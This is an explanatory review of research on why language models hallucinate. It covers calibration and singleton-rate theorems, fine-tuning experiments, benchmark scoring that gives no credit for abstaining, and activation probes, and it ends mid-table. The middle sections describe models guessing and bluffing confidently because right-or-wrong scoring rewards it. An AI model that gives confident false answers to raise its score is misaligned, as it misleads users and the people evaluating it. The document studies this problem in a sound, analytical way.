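The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. In one kind, the model rates an error above the threshold and so labels it valid. Half of the classification test is spread evenly over the errors, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model writes an error of this kind with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds more than twice its share of the test to err.

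The other kind of mistake is a valid string to which the model assigns a probability at or below the threshold. Suppose such strings make up a share q of the training distribution. They make up q/2 of the test, and doubling that gives q. If δ is small, the model also assigns a total probability of about q to all strings at or below the threshold. Only a little of this can belong to valid strings, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must belong to errors.

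As a small example of the theorem, suppose the training distribution consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common. There are 1,000 valid strings and 364,000 errors. A model that has learned only the names and the format gives each of the 365,000 strings a probability of 1/365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model labels every string an error. It misclassifies all the valid strings and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 0.5. No string is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%. If the model instead knew every date, err_iiv would be zero and the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

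Kalai and colleagues then extend the theorem to questions. Each prompt c has its own valid and wrong answers, so the term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For a birthday that is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are wrong.

The proof applies to any system fit to a distribution of text, as long as δ is small. The system does not have to be a transformer or predict one token at a time.

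### Why training pushes miscalibration towards zero

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, which makes its δ very large. The argument that base models hallucinate therefore depends on whether pre-training makes δ small.

Kalai and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss to show that it should. If a model gives 70% of its probability to strings above the threshold, but these strings make up only 60% of the training text, then δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probability of each of these strings by a factor s slightly below 1, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one, lowers the loss. In general, the slope of the loss with respect to s, at s = 1, is the model's total probability for those strings minus the training distribution's total, here 0.7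 − 0.6. The size of this slope is δ. Whenever δ isn't zero, the model could reduce its loss by adjusting s, so training hasn't reached a minimum. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, which is plausible for a large network.

A model can achieve a small δ without learning anything, simply by giving every string the same probability. Kalai and colleagues compare this requirement to checking whether a weather forecaster's average prediction matches the average amount of rain, which a forecaster can achieve by predicting the yearly average every day. The usual definition of calibration is stricter because it requires a match at every level of confidence.

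The direct evidence that base models are calibrated is weaker than the theory. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 before reinforcement learning fit the prediction, but they come from multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem concerns the calibration of freely written text. The theorem also requires calibration over pieces of information, not words. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly write gibberish.

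In these theorems, a model is "calibrated" if its output matches the frequencies of its training text. The word more commonly means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that says "I don't know" about every obscure birthday is badly calibrated in the theorems' sense, since the text nearly always gives a date, but its confidence may be entirely accurate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* therefore doesn't imply that a model with accurate confidence must hallucinate.

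### Facts that appear once

The Is-It-Valid theorem relates the error rate to the misclassification rate, but both are unknown. For facts with no pattern, researchers can estimate the misclassification rate from the training data, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species she has seen exactly once. Turing's estimate of the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is the share of these one-off sightings, 50/1,000, or 5%. Kalai and Vempala applied the same idea to facts in training data. They proved that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once, minus its miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. Kalai and colleagues extended this result to include prompts and the option to abstain.

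The later theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". With N training examples and |E_c| wrong answers to question c, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

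err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the examples are singletons and each birthday question has 364 wrong answers, the second term is 0.0055 and the third depends on the number of examples.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lowest possible error rate, if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | No information (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
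| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

With 100 million examples, the floor is about 0.18 − δ. With 10,000 examples, the statistical term is so large that the formula sets no useful floor. Kalai and colleagues chose the 20% figure as an illustration rather than measuring it in a real training set.

The full proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from the fact that if a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the trained model can't depend on it. The true date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the model has rated above the threshold, a classifier facing a date drawn this way is right half the time on average. So err_iiv is at least half the share of facts missing from the training data, and twice err_iiv is at least the whole share, which the singleton rate estimates.

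The theorem concerns facts that a model has never seen. Singletons, the facts it has seen once, only indicate how many unseen facts there are. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data, including all the singletons. For each unseen question, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. The lower and upper bounds are close together, so in this setting calibration forces a model to hallucinate at about the singleton rate and no more.

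These rates are averages that assume users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, and the text mentions famous people most. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the error rate will probably be higher. Kalai and colleagues also expect higher error rates if the training data contain errors or if each fact can be written in several ways.

Other departures from the assumptions could lower the rate. Many real facts aren't fully arbitrary. For example, a surname is a clue to a birthplace, and the year of a doctorate is a clue to a year of birth. A model can use such clues to do better than chance on people absent from its training data. For fully systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err.

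More text won't necessarily remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that under the power-law distributions common in language, a constant share of items often appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings and similar documents are full of details that nobody repeats. Developers also delete duplicated documents before training, which makes one-off facts more common. *Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound: its error term grows with the number of training documents, so past a certain size the bound gives no information. This doesn't show that a big enough corpus would prevent hallucination, because the errors can continue even where the bound no longer applies.

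Invented references are harder to explain this way. A published article usually appears on its authors' websites and in several indexes, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why models must make up titles. The same reasoning probably applies to Kalai's dissertation. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model must store many other things in the same weights.

### Testing the link between singletons and hallucination

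Nobody outside the big laboratories can easily vary how often each fact appears in a full pre-training run. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied this frequency with much smaller models.

Miao and Kearns first tested bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. They used film facts from IMDb, each a list of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They controlled how often facts were repeated, trained each model on 10,000 examples, and had it write 10,000 new ones. A list that matched no true fact counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

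The slope of a half doesn't refute the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. But Miao and Kearns didn't strictly check the inequality. The exact size of the effect varied a good deal with the type of model and data, so they tested only the direction of the relationships. Their experiment supports the claim that more singletons go with more hallucination, but not any particular figure for the size of the effect.

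They then tested the other half of the theory, that a worse-calibrated model could hallucinate less. In some runs, counting about 6% of the film facts one extra time halved the hallucination rate. The extra count made the models overconfident about those facts, so they produced them more often and produced uncertain combinations less often.

To test whether this holds for transformers, they fine-tuned four older models on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. With T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the change, though a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

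The paper's summary gives the 40% figure, but the results for the two GPT-2 models are more relevant to chatbots because those models have the decoder-only design that GPT models use. Their hallucination fell by 8–10%, and only when the examples were repeated early in training. Late repetition made it worse. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the four models.

Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write about whomever they liked, so a model could improve its score by sticking to a few biographies it had seen often. It can't do that when a user asks about a particular person. Miao and Kearns also warn that models may become inclined to bring up the repeated facts. Removing duplicates has benefits, too. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improves performance on new text and makes models less likely to reproduce training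 documents word for word.

The study appeared in a journal in February 2026. It lists its reviewers by initials and institution, and they appear to be Kalai and Vempala, so the study isn't a fully independent check on their theory.

### Other causes

The singleton bound sets a minimum for one type of fact under ideal conditions. Real models also go wrong for other reasons.

Some models make errors because they can't represent the relevant pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, completing "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the previous two words are "out of" in both cases. If the sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

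Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data can't have been the obstacle. Unlike a stranger's birthday, which no procedure can work out, the number of Ds follows from a rule, so a better procedure is enough to find it.

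Training text also contains plenty of errors, and base models copy them. Kalai and colleagues leave these errors out of their theorem to show that hallucination would occur even with perfect data, so cleaning the data won't be enough. Neither will adding more examples of people admitting ignorance. In their analysis, such examples lower the singleton rate because answers make up a smaller share of the text, but a language model still gives dates for unseen people as often as the text gives dates.

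Prompts can cause errors too. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that introduces a list of the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami, which no continuation could truthfully complete. Kalai and colleagues mention the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may mislead a model because it is unusual in the training text. Some questions also have answers that no computer can feasibly work out, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message.

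Models are less accurate on rare facts, even when those facts appear in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models were much more accurate on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in many pre-training documents. The models they tested are now outdated, but the small LMEnt models from 2025 show the same pattern.

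The singleton bound doesn't fully explain Kandpal's finding, since an ideal learner would need to see a fact only once. One possible reason is limited capacity. Gan and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which the number of facts a model could store rose in proportion to its size, so a small model can't store every fact in its training data. Another possible reason is that models store many rare facts but fail to recall them, and later research offers evidence for this.

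### Errors about facts the model has

If missing knowledge were the only cause of hallucination, a model that answers two questions correctly should also be able to combine the answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on assistants from four companies, with web search switched off.

The researchers took pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia and had Google's Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. The model being tested saw the two names and had to choose between them. The researchers also asked it about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. There were 2,925 such questions.

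| Model | Thinking setting | Error rate | Share of errors where the model answered both separate questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Without reasoning | 37.2% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | With reasoning | 10.6% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.5% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.2% | 80.4% |
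| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53.0% |

The models got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. When Hu and colleagues put the scientists' full profiles in the prompt, six of the eight set-ups made no mistakes and the worst erred 3.4% of the time. The models could therefore compare two profiles, but they had more trouble recalling the right fact while making the comparison. Some of the correct answers to the separate questions may have been lucky guesses, so the last column probably overstates how often the model had stored both facts. Gemini's low error rates also call for caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

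Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequency, theorizing that a common association from pre-training can outweigh the rarer one that the prompt requires. Asked to choose between Fermi and Einstein for a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, a model may answer Einstein because relativity and Einstein appear together so often. But their main theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. It follows easily from this assumption that the model will choose the more frequent one, so support for the theory must come mostly from the experiments.

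They support it only in part. All eight set-ups erred less when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if models simply preferred well-known names. Hu and colleagues conclude that the harmful associations link particular people to particular awards, institutions or fields. They may be right, but they couldn't measure how often these links occur in the training data of commercial models.

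A second test used 500 everyday choices. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, perhaps because text about short distances usually does, even though the car has to be there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Researchers who don't count reasoning mistakes as hallucinations would exclude these errors, but the scientist questions produce false statements about people. The singleton bound doesn't predict such errors, because the facts were available.

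### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a hypothetical function that gives the right answer to every possible input. No computable model can learn every computable function, so the paper concludes that any model used as a general problem-solver will hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a calculator connected to a database of questions and answers. This system can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because pre-training makes them calibrated. In a talk in December 2025, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

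The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Taken literally, the definition used by Xu and colleagues counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a right answer exists, so the database hallucinates constantly. If a hallucination has to be a false statement presented as fact, the database does not hallucinate, and the impossibility result no longer applies to systems that can abstain. It is still true that no system can answer everything correctly, and Kalai and colleagues accept this. They expect accuracy never to reach 100%, because some questions have no findable answer.

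The claim also means little without a rate of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala observe that any model that gives every string some probability will hallucinate occasionally, if only once in a trillion replies. *Innovation* therefore separates whether calibrated models hallucinate from how often they do, since only the frequency matters much to users.

The database is a poor assistant. A system can avoid all hallucination by never answering, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues cite related theoretical results showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

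For arbitrary facts, though, a model can avoid hallucinating and lose very few correct answers. The calibrated algorithm that memorises its training data is an example. When it has seen a person's birthday, it puts all the probability it gives to dates on that one. When it hasn't, it spreads the same total evenly over 365 dates. If it said "I don't know" in every case of the second kind, it would make no errors and would lose only its lucky guesses, 1 in 365 of the replaced answers. Its probabilities already distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't, and it writes false dates only because its training text contains dates. Real models don't separate the two so cleanly, and whether they learn to abstain after pre-training depends on what developers reward.

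## How fine-tuning and test scoring keep models guessing

Developers can use post-training to teach a base model to abstain, but parts of the process encourage it to guess. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on questions and answers written by people or other models. Some of these answers contain facts that the model never learned in pre-training. Later, developers compare versions of the model by their test scores, and most tests give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer.

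### Teaching new facts late

Several researchers suspected that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to invent answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, an older Google base model. They tested only this model, partly because they first had to find out which facts it already stored.

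The researchers took questions made from Wikidata triples, such as "Where is Paris located?", and asked the model each one ten times, using a different set of four example questions and answers in the prompt each time. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as "unknown". If the most probable answer was right all ten times, the fact was "highly known". If it was right only some of the time, the fact was "maybe known", and if only randomly drawn answers were ever right, it was "weakly known". For example, the capital of Toledo District was maybe known, because the model's most probable answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. About 36% of the facts were unknown and 24% were highly known.

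Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples hardly changed accuracy. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but its accuracy on other questions had fallen, most of all when the training set contained many unknown facts.

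A simple formula fits the results fairly well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the training examples are known, learning all of them adds about 3.7 points. Learning the unknown half then takes away about 4.2.

The losses included facts that the model had previously recalled reliably. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known ones fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Training only on highly known facts gave 40.5% accuracy over the whole test, compared with 43.6% for training on maybe-known facts. Training on maybe-known facts apparently helped the model produce other facts that it recalled unreliably.

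Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or by removing unknown facts from the training set. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took this kind of finding into account when it fine-tuned Llama 3. Developers can also keep the unknown questions but replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set that was half known and half unknown. The table converts their results into shares of all test questions.

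| Training answer for unknown facts | Passes | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, and extra training no longer increased them. The labels also reduced the number of correct answers.

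### How new facts damage old ones

Researchers can only estimate which facts a commercial model has learned. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this by training small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. The standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and current location. Software put the attributes into varied sentences, and the researchers held some phrasings back for testing, so a model couldn't do well just by memorising sentences.

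They compared each model's loss on the attributes with a "no knowledge" baseline. This is the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each birthplace or employer is but nothing about any individual. The models learned in three phases:

1. They quickly learned the general frequencies and reached the baseline.
2. They stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
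3. They began to learn which attributes belonged to whom.

During the middle phase, when performance plateaued, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the position where the model must give the answer. Zucchet and colleagues checked this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed through this phase, and the plateau disappeared. Mentioning some people more often than others shortened the plateau, as did starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later.

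Hallucination appeared in the third phase, when the models started to learn individuals and also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in the training data. A model at the baseline already writes false biographies, which are hallucinations by the plain definition, since it can only guess. But its probabilities reflect how little it has learned. Once it has learned some individuals, it is more confident about a stranger's birthplace than the evidence warrants. In this respect the networks did worse than the calibrated algorithm that Kalai and colleagues describe. They were still less confident about strangers than about people in the training data, so their probabilities gave some indication of which facts they lacked.

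Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, while the models had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The models learned the new biographies after much longer training, and mixing in old biographies partly restored performance on the original people. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such loss, so the new facts, rather than the extra training, must have caused the collapse.

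Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a tiny feed-forward network without attention showed the same behaviour on a simple association task. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts mainly corrupt associations stored in the feed-forward layers. Their models are far smaller than a chatbot, and all their facts are arbitrary, so the size of the effect may be different in a chatbot.

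Gekhman and colleagues favour a different explanation, that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. They point out that training on questions such as where a place is located also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. But their model answered every question from the start, so a greater willingness to answer can't by itself explain why it got familiar facts wrong.

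*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers better evidence for interference between facts. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It didn't make these mistakes when the invented place had a code for a name, Loc_fcfb42, even with many new facts. Both kinds of training teach a model to state something it had no basis for, but only the city-like name resembles names it already knows. Freezing some of the weights protected the old facts but prevented the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from its earlier output probabilities, let it learn new facts and keep the old ones.

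The habit of answering probably matters more when the model lacks the fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as their training examples responded to such questions. If those examples gave a date, the model gives a date, and if they said "I don't know", it tends to abstain.

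### Why guessing raises the score

On a test that counts only correct answers, the model that Gekhman and colleagues taught to abstain would score 36.3% instead of 43.0%, although it gave far fewer wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues think such incentives to guess are a main reason hallucinations persist after post-training.

Their Observation 1 concerns tests that award one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including an abstention. On such tests, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero, so any answer with some chance of being right is better. Such an answer always exists, because there are finitely many possible responses and at least one must be correct, so they can't all have probability zero.

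A model that guesses random dates for 10,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, yet it will still outscore a model that abstains every time. Web search doesn't change the incentive to guess, because guessing is still the best option when the search finds nothing reliable.

OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 paper illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions.

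| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than the small GPT-5 model but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If the test deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, the GPT-5 model would score higher. It isn't reliable either, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The models also differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. However, Kalai and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that the GPT-5 model became more accurate than o4-mini once the questions included the scoring rules, apparently because it had abstained on some questions it could answer correctly.

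Test scores affect models indirectly, by influencing which training data, methods and versions of a model developers keep. Developers may reject a technique that reduces hallucination if it also lowers accuracy. To see how common the problem is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in June 2025. They took most from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions.

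Nine of the ten tests marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Using language models as graders can also reward bluffing, because they sometimes accept long, incorrect answers.

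Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This helps, but it doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that always answered wrongly and gave its confidence as 0% would have a perfect calibration score.

The review covers only the leaderboards that get the most attention. HELM's wider collection of tests includes questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. One describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing after a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

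### Why post-training can damage calibration

Right-or-wrong rewards may also help explain why a model's probabilities become less reliable after reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B 40%, and each is right that often. In pre-training, the loss is lowest if the model keeps these probabilities. In reinforcement learning with one point for each correct answer, a model that samples answers at those rates earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average. If it always chooses A, it earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

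The loss of calibration that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 fits this account. But the measurements cover one model from 2023 on multiple-choice questions with four options, and they don't show which part of post-training caused the change.

Fine-tuning should change the base model's probabilities somewhat, because a model can't learn to abstain otherwise. But the change does harm if the model also loses an accurate estimate of which answers are likely to be right, because it needs that estimate to abstain at the right times.

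### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests charge for wrong answers and tell the model the price. The test sets a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

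| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

The September 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above a 67% chance of being right. It also wrongly describes "behavioural calibration", the behaviour that scores best at every threshold, as abstaining when the chance of being right is above the threshold. A model with this property abstains when that chance is below the threshold. The 2026 paper states both points correctly.

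Some exams already penalise wrong answers, as India's JEE engineering entrance exam does and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state the penalty and that established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, adopt this practice. The right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A single hidden penalty would therefore favour models whose level of caution happened to match it. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess freely when the confidence threshold t is 0 and be cautious when it is 0.9.

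Kalai and colleagues tried these "open rubrics" on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that part of the comparison tests a different procedure.)

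The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by writing "I don't know" every time. So telling a model the penalty for an error changes its behaviour but doesn't make its confidence accurate.

### Adoption and objections

Some test makers and developers already score or report abstentions separately from errors. AA-Omniscience's net score in effect subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5, but a full open rubric would also tell the model the size of the penalty. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the source of the SimpleQA comparison, lists accuracy, errors and abstentions separately.

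Kalai and colleagues want more than this because they doubt that specialised tests can outweigh the accuracy scores on the main leaderboards. Stanford's 2025 AI Index report partly supports their doubt, noting that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

Their explanation leaves open how much of current assistants' guessing comes from test scores. Base models guess before anyone ranks them on a leaderboard, and the experiment with open rubrics gave new instructions to finished models instead of training models under different scoring rules. OpenAI also released a small GPT-5 model that abstained on half of SimpleQA and was less accurate than its predecessor, so accuracy scores evidently don't prevent such a release, though they may discourage it.

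Other objections concern what the scoring leaves out. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that tests and regulations focus on verifiably false statements and neglect fluent text that misleads people without failing a fact check. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't catch a reply that is accurate in every detail but gives a distorted picture. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and the many ways to express partial doubt.

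Penalties also work only if wrong answers tend to come with low confidence. Hu and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong scientist even though they could answer the relevant questions about both candidates separately. If a strong but misleading association produces such an error, the model may be confident enough to answer at any threshold. Their test made the models choose between two names, so it doesn't show how often the models would have abstained.

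Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions scoring but keep guessing in normal conversation. So developers would still have to choose a default confidence threshold and train the model to follow it when a prompt doesn't state one.

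## Why researchers look inside the model

A model can abstain at the right times only if its computations contain some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, telling models the penalty for an error did not reveal a reliable sign. Many researchers therefore look for one in the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute while producing an answer. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior.

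### The argument

Researchers rarely set out the whole case for this approach, but it comes down to four premises:

1. The text of a false answer doesn't reveal that it is false.
2. The same false answer can have different causes, which need different remedies.
3. The model's activations carry information that its answer doesn't.
4. The weights hold facts in places specific enough to act on.

The three invented titles for Kalai's dissertation contain no sign that they are false. Yu and colleagues add that the scores a model gives to possible next tokens often look similar for true and false completions. They write that "black box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, offer "little insight into the internal mechanisms of factual errors". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call these mechanisms "poorly understood, limiting our ability to solve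 this problem". Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, draw a comparison with medicine, where research on how cells divide has informed cancer treatment.

The medical comparison depends on the idea that one symptom can have several causes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, sometimes gave the right protein mutation, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A model that had learned the wrong target from its training text would answer G12D every time. A user who sees the wrong answer once can't tell these cases apart. The first model may only need help recalling the right answer, while the second needs a correction. Yu and colleagues also distinguish two internal causes, too little information about the subject and a failure to select the right piece of it.

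*Large Language Model Safety*, a survey by Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), makes the most ambitious version of the argument. They write that interpretability can identify where a model stores facts and how it recalls them, so that developers can edit the facts, "thereby avoiding hallucinations". Their example is an edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, which shows that developers can change a fact but also makes the model wrong. They concede that updating related knowledge and preventing forgetting need more research.

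This version requires facts to be stored in identifiable places. In a more modest version, a developer could make the system abstain when its activations indicate that an answer is probably wrong, without knowing where it stores any facts.

### Reading activations with a probe

Researchers test whether activations contain this information by training probes. They ask a model many questions, compare its answers with a key, and label each answer right or wrong. For each answer they also record an activation vector, h, from one layer and one token. They then fit a small classifier, usually of this form:

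probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts only the probe's weights, w, and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers then test the probe on new questions and often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

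Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, reported that the activations of LLaMA models differed between genuine and fabricated answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured how useful such differences are. They tested the base and assistant versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. They counted every error as a hallucination, including wrong sums, but excluded refusals.

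Many earlier probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt or of the reply. In a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, so Orgad and colleagues used the activations at that word. The table gives AUCs for the two assistant models on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test for gender stereotypes (WinoBias) and maths.

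| What the detector reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, WinoBias | Llama 3, maths |
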